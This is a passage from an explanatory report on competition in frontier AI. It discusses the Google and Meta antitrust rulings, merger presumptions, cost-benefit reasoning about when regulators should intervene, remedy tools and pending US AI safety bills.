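The prospect of AI competition helped persuade Mehta not to ban Google from paying for default placement. He also worried that a ban would hurt companies that receive the payments, such as Apple and Mozilla. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, mainly because he thought the government had overreached in asking for it. But he prohibited exclusive contracts, including those for Google's Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He said he was willing to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

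Mehta's approach is a sensible way to rely on uncertain entry, because he protected the entrants and left himself room to correct the remedy. But if his prediction is wrong, Google's rivals bear the harm while they wait. ChatGPT's large lead among AI assistants shows that Google has not extended its dominance to that business, but it is not a measure of how much competition Google's search engine now faces.

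Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the whole verdict reversed and argues that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law.

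The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out Mehta's order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

### Meta and entry that had already happened

In *FTC v. Meta*, the FTC argued that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Meta competing mainly with Snapchat. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the case, whatever power it had held earlier.

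Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch videos from strangers. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time, and 7 per cent of their Instagram time, viewing content from friends. He also had evidence that when TikTok or Meta's apps became unavailable, many users moved to the other company's apps or to YouTube. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market, and that including TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

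TikTok had already entered and taken users' time from Meta when Boasberg ruled, so he did not need to predict entry. His decision is therefore good evidence that a leader can lose its power through entry, but weak support for excusing a leader because entry may come. TikTok launched in the US in 2018, six years after Meta bought Instagram. If Meta had defended that purchase in 2012 by predicting a successful newcomer, it would have been right, but the newcomer would have arrived far too late to count as timely. The decision also doesn't show that Meta's purchases were harmless before TikTok entered.

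The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, lost almost five years later, and appealed in January 2026. If Boasberg's approach stands, a developer accused of monopoly could benefit from delay. During a case that long, a frontier AI market could pass through several generations of models and a new leader could emerge. A case against the old leader might then fail even if that company had excluded rivals.

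### Who should bear the burden of proof

Evidence about innovation is often inconclusive, so the outcome of a merger review may depend on what the regulator assumes at the start. Shapiro proposes a rebuttable presumption that a merger will slow innovation if it combines two of a very few important, direct research rivals. The companies could overcome it by showing that the merger would let them keep more of the value of their inventions, or combine assets in a way that made them better at research. Katz and Shelanski prefer to start by assuming that a merger has a neutral effect on innovation, and then examine the facts. But if a merger would create a monopoly, they too would presume harm unless the companies showed otherwise.

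Shapiro's example is Genzyme's purchase of Novazyme in 2001. The two companies were the only ones developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The FTC investigated after the deal had closed and decided in January 2004 not to challenge it. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued partly that economic research had not established a general causal relationship between competition and innovation. He also found no evidence that the merger had slowed work on the treatments. Commissioner Mozelle Thompson dissented because the merger had ended the race between the two companies.

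Shapiro agrees with Muris's general statement about the research but thinks it does not settle a case like this. A company that developed the first treatment would have gained a new market, and its rival could have taken sales from it with a better treatment. The merger removed that pressure. Shapiro would have challenged it unless the companies could show a large enough benefit to their research. Genzyme won American approval for a treatment in 2006, but this can't show who was right because nobody knows when two competing companies would have finished.

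Katz and Shelanski's exception would probably have covered the Genzyme-Novazyme merger too, because it left only one company in that line of research. Their disagreement with Shapiro matters more when three or four rivals remain, as could happen in frontier AI. In the earlier example, Shapiro would presume a merger of B and C was harmful if few other companies did comparable research. Katz and Shelanski would want specific evidence of harm to innovation, although the merger could still be blocked because of its effect on prices.

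Suppose regulators review ten such mergers, seven of which would slow innovation, and the evidence is not decisive in any of them. Shapiro's presumption would block all ten and lose the benefits of three, while a neutral starting point would allow all ten, including the seven harmful ones. The choice depends on how common harmful mergers are and which mistake does more harm. There is a good case for Shapiro's presumption in frontier AI, because merging developers know their own research plans far better than a regulator does, and a regulator cannot easily separate them once they have combined models and staff.

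The new European merger guidelines also include an "innovation shield", which may give a favourable presumption to deals involving small innovative companies or research projects. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control?* describes one of the draft's five conditions for the shield, for when a company buys a research project that overlaps with its existing business. The merged company's market share must not exceed 40 per cent, and at least three competitors must have independent projects. Anthropic, with 55 per cent of business spending on model access, would probably not qualify under that condition if it bought a similar developer, but a smaller developer might.

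### Dominance without a merger

The test for future entry applies only when developers merge or exclude rivals. A developer does not violate American antitrust law merely by becoming dominant through its own growth. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished deliberately acquiring or maintaining monopoly power from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Trinko* (2004), it added that charging monopoly prices is not illegal by itself, because the chance to charge them encourages companies to take risks and innovate. This reasoning is very close to Schumpeter's defence of temporary monopoly, but the law does not require the monopoly to be temporary.

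Suppose one developer reaches a 70 per cent share by buying its main rival, and another reaches the same share by using its models to improve their successors faster than anyone else does. Customers may have equally little choice either way. If a regulator challenges the purchase, the first developer will need good evidence that new competitors will enter the market. The second developer does not have to show that anyone will enter. To win a case against it, the government would have to prove both that it had monopoly power and that it had excluded rivals by improper means.

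European law leaves a similar gap. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position but not dominance itself. The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026) lists examples of abuse from the Commission's September guidelines, including predatory pricing, exclusive dealing and refusal to supply. A dominant developer that avoided such abuses could keep its position as long as its models stayed ahead.

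A court may decline to break up a company even after finding a violation. Judge Mehta found that Google had broken the law but left the company intact, and in September 2026 another judge refused to break up its advertising technology business. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

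## Choosing whether to tolerate, watch or intervene

A regulator has to decide how to treat a leading developer before anyone knows whether rivals will overtake it. The regulator can tolerate the leader's position, watch and prepare to act later, or intervene now. Any of these may be a mistake, so the choice depends on how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the regulator could undo.

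### Weighing two possible mistakes

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that entry will erode a developer's lead. If it intervenes when entry would have eroded the lead anyway, it does 10 units of harm to society, perhaps by discouraging investment. If it does nothing and the developer's dominance lasts, the harm is 40 units.

The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The expected loss from intervening is 0.7 × 10 = 7, assuming the intervention works. The regulator should therefore intervene, even though it thinks entry will probably succeed. Doing nothing would be better only if the chance of successful entry were above 0.8.

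Now suppose the regulator could wait to see whether entry happens and, if it does not, undo three quarters of the harm. Lasting dominance would then cost 10 instead of 40, so the expected cost of waiting is 3 and the regulator should wait. In general, waiting is better than intervening now if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*H* < *pC*,

where *p* is the chance that entry erodes the lead, *r* is the share of the harm that later action would undo, *H* is the harm from lasting dominance and *C* is the cost of a needless intervention. With the numbers above, the regulator should wait if it could later undo more than about 42 per cent of the harm.

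Litigation may not achieve that. If the harm builds up evenly over five years and a case takes three, a victory can prevent at most 40 per cent of it. The expected cost of waiting is then 7.2, slightly more than the cost of intervening now. If the regulator also has only an even chance of winning, that expected cost rises to 9.6. These assumptions are not especially pessimistic, since the FTC's case against Meta took almost five years and the FTC lost.

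If early intervention would prevent only half of the harm, its expected cost is 7 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, which is higher than the expected cost of doing nothing. The regulator therefore needs both a reason to worry and a remedy that is likely to work.

Low-cost preparation may be better than waiting or a large early intervention. Suppose later action would undo only a quarter of the harm, so that waiting has an expected cost of 9. The regulator could spend 1 on collecting data about developers' access to chips and limiting exclusive contracts. If this let it undo three quarters of the harm later, the expected remaining harm would be 3, for a total expected cost of 4. Watching is most useful when it includes steps like these, which keep later action possible.

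The answer can differ between parts of the industry. Many companies can run an open-weight model, so the chance that entry will erode one host's lead might be 0.95. A regulator could safely tolerate a large market share in hosting. For a catastrophic accident, *r* is close to zero. But adding rivals may not prevent such an accident, so the regulator has to assess safety rules separately from measures to encourage entry.

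### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint think regulators overestimate the harm from concentration and underestimate the harm from intervening. *Dynamic Competition in Antitrust Law* (Sidak and Teece, 2009) argues that antitrust should put less weight on market shares and more on potential competition and firms' capabilities. On this approach, Meta's chips and research staff would count for more than its small share of sales to businesses.

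Sidak and Teece point out that innovation can change a market's structure, as well as the other way round. ITIF quotes Teece's summary that "innovation drives competition as assuredly as competition drives innovation." A high market share that a regulator treats as the cause of weak competition may therefore be the result of a successful invention.

Sidak and Teece also cite a 2003 review by Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston, who found little evidence that past antitrust interventions had directly benefited consumers. The finding is a good reason to ask how a proposed remedy would work, but it is weaker evidence that enforcement does no good, because the law may also deter mergers and exclusionary contracts that companies would otherwise attempt.

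Sidak and Teece think economists long ago settled the debate over whether innovation requires monopoly, in favour of some form of rivalry. They note that Schumpeter emphasised entrepreneurs and small firms in 1911 but large firms with market power by 1942. They find the earlier view more appealing today, partly because venture capital can pay for small firms' research. Their argument for restraint therefore depends on newcomers being able to raise money and challenge the leaders.

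ITIF adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that nobody could know in advance how large firms should be or how many an industry needed, and that this had to be discovered through competition. ITIF infers that regulators should be more willing to see blocking a merger as excluding a new competitor, the merged firm. But Hayek's point is also a reason for caution about mergers. If nobody knows the right number of developers, combining two of them ends a test of whether the industry needs both, and that test would be hard to restart.

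Large firms can also threaten one another. ITIF quotes Hayek's remark that size had become "the most effective antidote to the power of size", because a giant in one industry can afford to enter another. Google and Meta did this when they used money from advertising to develop AI models. Such competition is less reassuring if the giants also supply computing power to smaller challengers or own stakes in them.

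ITIF's test for investigating a lasting leader requires, among other things, that the leader has failed to innovate, so a frontier developer that spends heavily on research could avoid investigation for years even while it shut out rivals. A regulator using this test would need to examine exclusion separately, because the leader's innovation does not show that its rivals have had a fair chance.

### Double harm to displaced workers

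One argument for acting early is that a dominant AI developer's prices could affect much of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows how workers who lose their jobs to AI could be harmed twice, first when companies adopt the technology and again when its supplier uses its market power.

Suppose a company makes a product with $4 of skilled work and $6 of other work. AI can do the other work, and a competitive supplier would charge $1 for it, cutting the company's costs from $10 to $5. The displaced workers all look for jobs in another part of the economy, and their wages there fall by a third. If they spend half their income on the product and other prices stay the same, their wages buy about 6 per cent less than before.

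A monopoly supplier can charge up to $4 for the AI instead of $1, because the displaced workers' wages have fallen by a third and hiring them back would cost the company $4. At that price, the company's costs are $8 instead of $5, and the product's price falls by 20 per cent instead of 50. The displaced workers can now buy about 25 per cent less than they could before AI.

Normally, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, because some companies go back to employing people. But in Athey and Scott Morton's main model, companies either adopt AI fully or not at all. A price increase too small to make them abandon AI therefore raises the cost of living without creating jobs for the workers AI displaced.

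The supplier can also charge each company a fixed fee for access. If the fee raises companies' fixed costs by a quarter and total spending does not change, a fifth fewer companies can survive, so customers have fewer products to choose from. Capping only the price per use may not help much, because the supplier can raise the access fee instead. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government may need to control both the access fee and the price per use, and also help displaced workers find productive jobs, such as those in health care or education.

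These results assume that a country buys AI from a single foreign supplier whose profits stay abroad. This assumption poorly fits the United States in 2026, where several developers compete and many of the profits would go to American shareholders. It better fits a small country that imports AI, particularly if one developer pulls ahead of the rest.

Athey and Scott Morton mention a danger that would make delay harmful, though the model does not itself show that governments must act early. A country may lose skills and suppliers as AI replaces domestic production, and find them expensive to rebuild. It would then have a weaker alternative when negotiating with the AI supplier. In the error-cost example, this would reduce the share of the harm that later action could undo.

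Athey and Scott Morton also warn that limiting profits too aggressively could discourage investment in frontier AI. The OECD says that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may allow concentration to become so entrenched that remedies are hard to carry out.

### Interests on both sides

ITIF's corporate supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Several of the same companies are members of CCIA, which commissioned the RBB Economics report on competition in generative AI. Sidak chairs the consultancy Criterion Economics, and Teece has co-founded consultancies whose economists testify in antitrust cases. All of them may benefit, directly or through their clients, if regulators leave large technology companies alone.

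Critics of concentration have interests too. The AI Now Institute relies on philanthropic foundations that want to limit corporate power. Gahntz is a senior adviser at the Economic Democracy Fund and a senior fellow at Mozilla, though he writes in a personal capacity. Mozilla's browser competes with Google's, but Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google. Athey and Scott Morton have both been chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Athey has also consulted for Microsoft, and Scott Morton for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

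These connections are a reason to check which facts and assumptions each side chooses, but they do not show which side is right. Anyone can examine the reasoning of a published economic model, whoever paid its creators.

### An industry's life cycle

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) offers the most detailed argument for waiting. In its model, a new technology attracts many small firms with high running costs. Each has some chance of discovering how to produce cheaply at scale. Those that succeed become large, and most of the others eventually leave. The American car industry followed a similar path, with about two decades of heavy entry before a shakeout and concentration.

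Free entry can produce too few firms, because a newcomer's profits do not fully reflect its benefits to customers. It can also produce too many, because a newcomer has no reason to count the profits it takes from existing firms as a cost. Small firms may also stay in the market too long, each hoping that the others will leave first.

The benefits that newcomers bring to customers and the profits they take from other firms can offset one another. In some cases, an industry ends up with a few large firms, and a government could not improve on that result if all it could do was help small ones. A regulator therefore cannot decide whether to intervene just from knowing that firms compete through innovation. It also has to know how the two effects compare.

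Beraja and Buera next consider industries that would otherwise end up with too few firms. The government can subsidise small firms' fixed costs but cannot control prices or make small firms large. The right time to help depends on how much cheaper it is to produce at scale.

Suppose an industry will end up with two large firms when three would be better. Each small firm sells almost nothing, spends $100 million a year, and has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming large. Becoming the second large firm is worth $2.4 billion, an expected gain of $120 million a year, so small firms keep trying without help. Becoming the third is worth only $1.6 billion, or $80 million a year, so they all leave once two have succeeded. A subsidy of $20 million a year to each small firm, starting only then, would keep them trying until there was a third.

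Early subsidies would be unnecessary here because small firms enter for the chance to become large. If small and large firms had similar costs, small firms would depend more on their current sales, and the government would have to support them throughout the industry's life. In Beraja and Buera's numerical examples, late subsidies are enough when a small firm's unit cost is twice a large firm's, but the largest subsidies come early when it is 1.7 times a large firm's.

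Waiting also requires the government to keep its promises. If firms expect the government to help create a third large competitor, becoming the second is worth less to them, say $1.9 billion instead of $2.4 billion. The expected gain falls to $95 million a year, and small firms leave too soon. The government could keep them in the industry by promising a more generous subsidy later, but once two firms had become large, it would be tempted to pay less. If firms do not trust the promise, the government has to support them earlier as well.

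Another exception, which matters even more for AI, arises when the first large firm can block small ones cheaply. That firm will become a lasting monopolist unless the government intervenes as soon as it emerges. A credible threat to support its rivals might be enough, because the firm would have no reason to pay to block them if it expected the government to undo the effect. The case for waiting is therefore weakest where a leader controls something its challengers need.

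### Does the life-cycle model fit frontier AI?

Beraja and Buera apply their results to 155 digital and AI industries, using data on venture-backed companies. For each industry, they divide the number of employees at a firm near the top of the size range by the number at a firm near the bottom. This ratio was about 40 in the median industry, compared with 33 in the car industry when the number of manufacturers peaked. They conclude that most digital and AI industries need less early support than car making did.

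The comparison is weak evidence about frontier developers. In the AI data, a company with 300 employees is in the same category as one with 9,000. The car data measure size by sales instead of employees. They also include only about 55 manufacturers at the peak, compared with about 275 in another source. Since the missing manufacturers were mostly small, the true ratio for cars was probably higher than 33, and perhaps higher than the ratio for AI.

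In the main version of the model, a small firm's chance of becoming large also stays the same over time, but self-improving AI could make that chance fall as the leaders advance. In the example above, ten small firms with a 5 per cent chance each year would produce another large firm after two years on average. If the chance fell to 1 per cent, this would take ten years, and the subsidy would have to rise from $20 million to $84 million per firm each year. Waiting is much less attractive if it makes later support slower to work and more expensive.

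Large firms never leave the industry in this model, so it cannot show whether newcomers will displace today's leaders. It also leaves out accidents and political power. The model gives regulators a good reason not to subsidise every AI start-up now just because the industry may concentrate later, but much less reason to ignore a leader that is blocking rivals.

### What each tool does

Regulators have several ways to strengthen the threat of entry, and some of these also affect safety.

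| Tool | Effect on the threat of entry | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Keeps existing challengers independent but does not create new ones | Preserves different approaches to AI, but can also keep a race close |
| Interoperability and data portability | Makes it easier for customers to leave | Can expose private data unless rival services meet a security standard |
| Non-discriminatory access to chips and cloud computing | Stops suppliers from cutting off their own competitors | Adds developers for regulators to supervise |
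| Public computing power | Reduces the sunk cost of training a model | Lets the government require safety tests from its users |
| Support for open-weight models | Makes entry behind the frontier cheaper | Helps outsiders study models, but nobody can recall a dangerous one |
| Licensing | Adds cost, delay and the risk of refusal | Can hold every developer to a minimum standard |

Merger control is the easiest intervention to justify while the future is uncertain. A regulator that wrongly blocks a merger can approve a new proposal later, although the companies may have lost time and money. It may be unable to undo a merger that it wrongly approved.

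Gahntz identifies four policies that would help in all or most of his four scenarios for the AI market: interoperability (letting products from different companies work together), easier switching between cloud providers, strategic use of government purchasing, and conditions on public spending on AI. A regulator can choose these without knowing which scenario will occur. But a government that buys AI from several developers should still check that each meets its security requirements.

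Security concerns about AI agents could also strengthen the leaders. The OECD warns that these concerns could raise switching costs and encourage companies to bundle AI with security products. A public standard for connecting agents to email or files would let newcomers compete without asking customers to accept weaker protection.

A rule on fair access to chips does not increase their supply, so a shortage can still hold back newcomers. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 chips and orders for 150,000, so it gives every buyer two thirds of its order. A newcomer that ordered 30,000 for a training run gets 20,000, which could make the run take 50% longer. A leader that already owns other chips may suffer much less from the shortage, even though the supplier treated both equally.

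Public computing power could help more. In the earlier entry calculation, a newcomer that risked $10 billion needed an advantage lasting 6.7 years to break even. If free public computing covered $4 billion of that, it would need only four years. The government could choose recipients with promising methods and require them to test their models before release. But it might choose badly and attract inefficient entrants, as the subsidy did in Bao and Eeckhout's simulations.

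Open-weight models make entry cheaper, but the OECD warns that open software and common standards can create networks of compatible products that mainly benefit the first companies to build them. Public support would help entrants more if it went to models and tools that work on chips from several makers.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so the reasoning about error costs applies to government support for open models too. If testers later find that a model helps people make a weapon, the developer cannot retrieve the copies. A government could support open models whose abilities are already widely available, while requiring stricter tests for any that would make a dangerous ability available to everyone for the first time.

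### Licensing and the bills before Congress

Under a licensing system, developers need official approval before they train or release certain models. As with other safety rules, the cost of complying burdens small companies most. Another $50 million for tests and lawyers would hardly affect a company's decision to spend $10 billion on reaching the frontier.

The risk of being refused a license could be a more serious barrier at the frontier. In the earlier example, the newcomer had a 0.5 chance of producing a competitive model. If a regulator refused to license one in five such models, the chance of a profitable release would fall to 0.4, and the newcomer's advantage would have to last 8.3 years instead of 6.7. Clear tests that developers can run early in training would reduce that risk without lowering the safety standard.

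Delay would also cost newcomers money. By Epoch AI's figures, a newcomer that waits three months for approval while rivals sell the same ability may have to charge about a third of the original price. Established developers would also have to wait for approval of new models, but they could keep selling older ones.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

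Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the models' safety. The main danger for entry is that newcomers will have to queue for verification. If only a few organisations are qualified to verify models and the leaders book most of their time, newcomers will reach the market later even though everyone faces the same rules. The regulator could prevent this by reserving some of the verifiers' time for first-time applicants.

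Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It also uses independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. That would probably make entry easier than under the MONITOR Act, but it would leave developers more room to compete by skipping precautions.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. An agency within the Commerce Department could also require developers to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to keep humans in control of AI research.

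The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would give developers a reason to prevent such harm even where competition does not. But liability has less effect on a newcomer that couldn't pay for a major accident. Requiring insurance would help protect victims but make entry more expensive.

If the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth slowed every developer equally, they would protect the leaders. A fixed ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, so Congress could reduce the conflict between safety and entry by setting a ceiling instead of limiting growth.

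Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but see timing as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and several generations of models could appear in that time. The executive branch is moving faster on safety audits and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

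Some consumer and safety groups want Congress to make outside checks permanent. In a September letter to the Senate, they and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by government instead of AI companies.

### Signs that call for action

A regulator that chooses to watch should decide in advance what evidence would make it act. These signs would justify at least an urgent investigation:

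- Followers with enough money and chips take longer to match each of three successive leading models, especially on long tasks. The regulator should then consider giving challengers access to public computing power or to the leader's technology.
- A leader earns far more than its total costs on several successive models, while no challenger gains many customers. The regulator should look for the barrier that is protecting those profits.
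- Fewer customers move their work after a rival releases a better or cheaper model. If data formats or exclusive contracts are the cause, the regulator can require portability or limit the contracts.
- A challenger has customers waiting but cannot buy computing power that the same supplier sells to others on similar terms. This calls for a quick order on access, because the challenger may fail before a court decides the case.
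- A leader tries to buy its closest challenger or hire most of its researchers. A regulator should be equally alert if investors stop funding a challenger and a leader offers to rescue it, which is the danger Wheeler sees in a bust.
- A developer weakens an important safeguard because a rival has not adopted it. More entry could make this worse, so the regulator should apply the safeguard to every developer at the frontier.

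Most of these signs can have harmless causes. Followers may fall behind for a year because a new method takes time to learn, and a supplier may refuse an order because it has no chips left. So the regulator has to consider how often a sign would appear even if entry was going to succeed.

Suppose followers' delays would lengthen in 60 per cent of cases where dominance lasts, but also in 20 per cent of cases where entry erodes the lead. The regulator starts with a 0.3 chance of lasting dominance. Once it observes longer delays, that chance rises to

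(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56.

If later action could still undo three quarters of the harm, the expected loss from waiting is now about 5.6, compared with 4.4 from intervening. The regulator was right to wait at first but should now act. The case for acting is even stronger if the longer delays also reduce the share of the harm that later action could undo.

Announcing the signs in advance would make it harder for a leader to persuade officials to wait for one more model. Investors would also know when to expect intervention, so they would not have to treat every successful product as a regulatory risk. The regulator should collect the necessary data now, because it cannot measure changes in how long rivals take to catch up, or in access to chips, without earlier figures.
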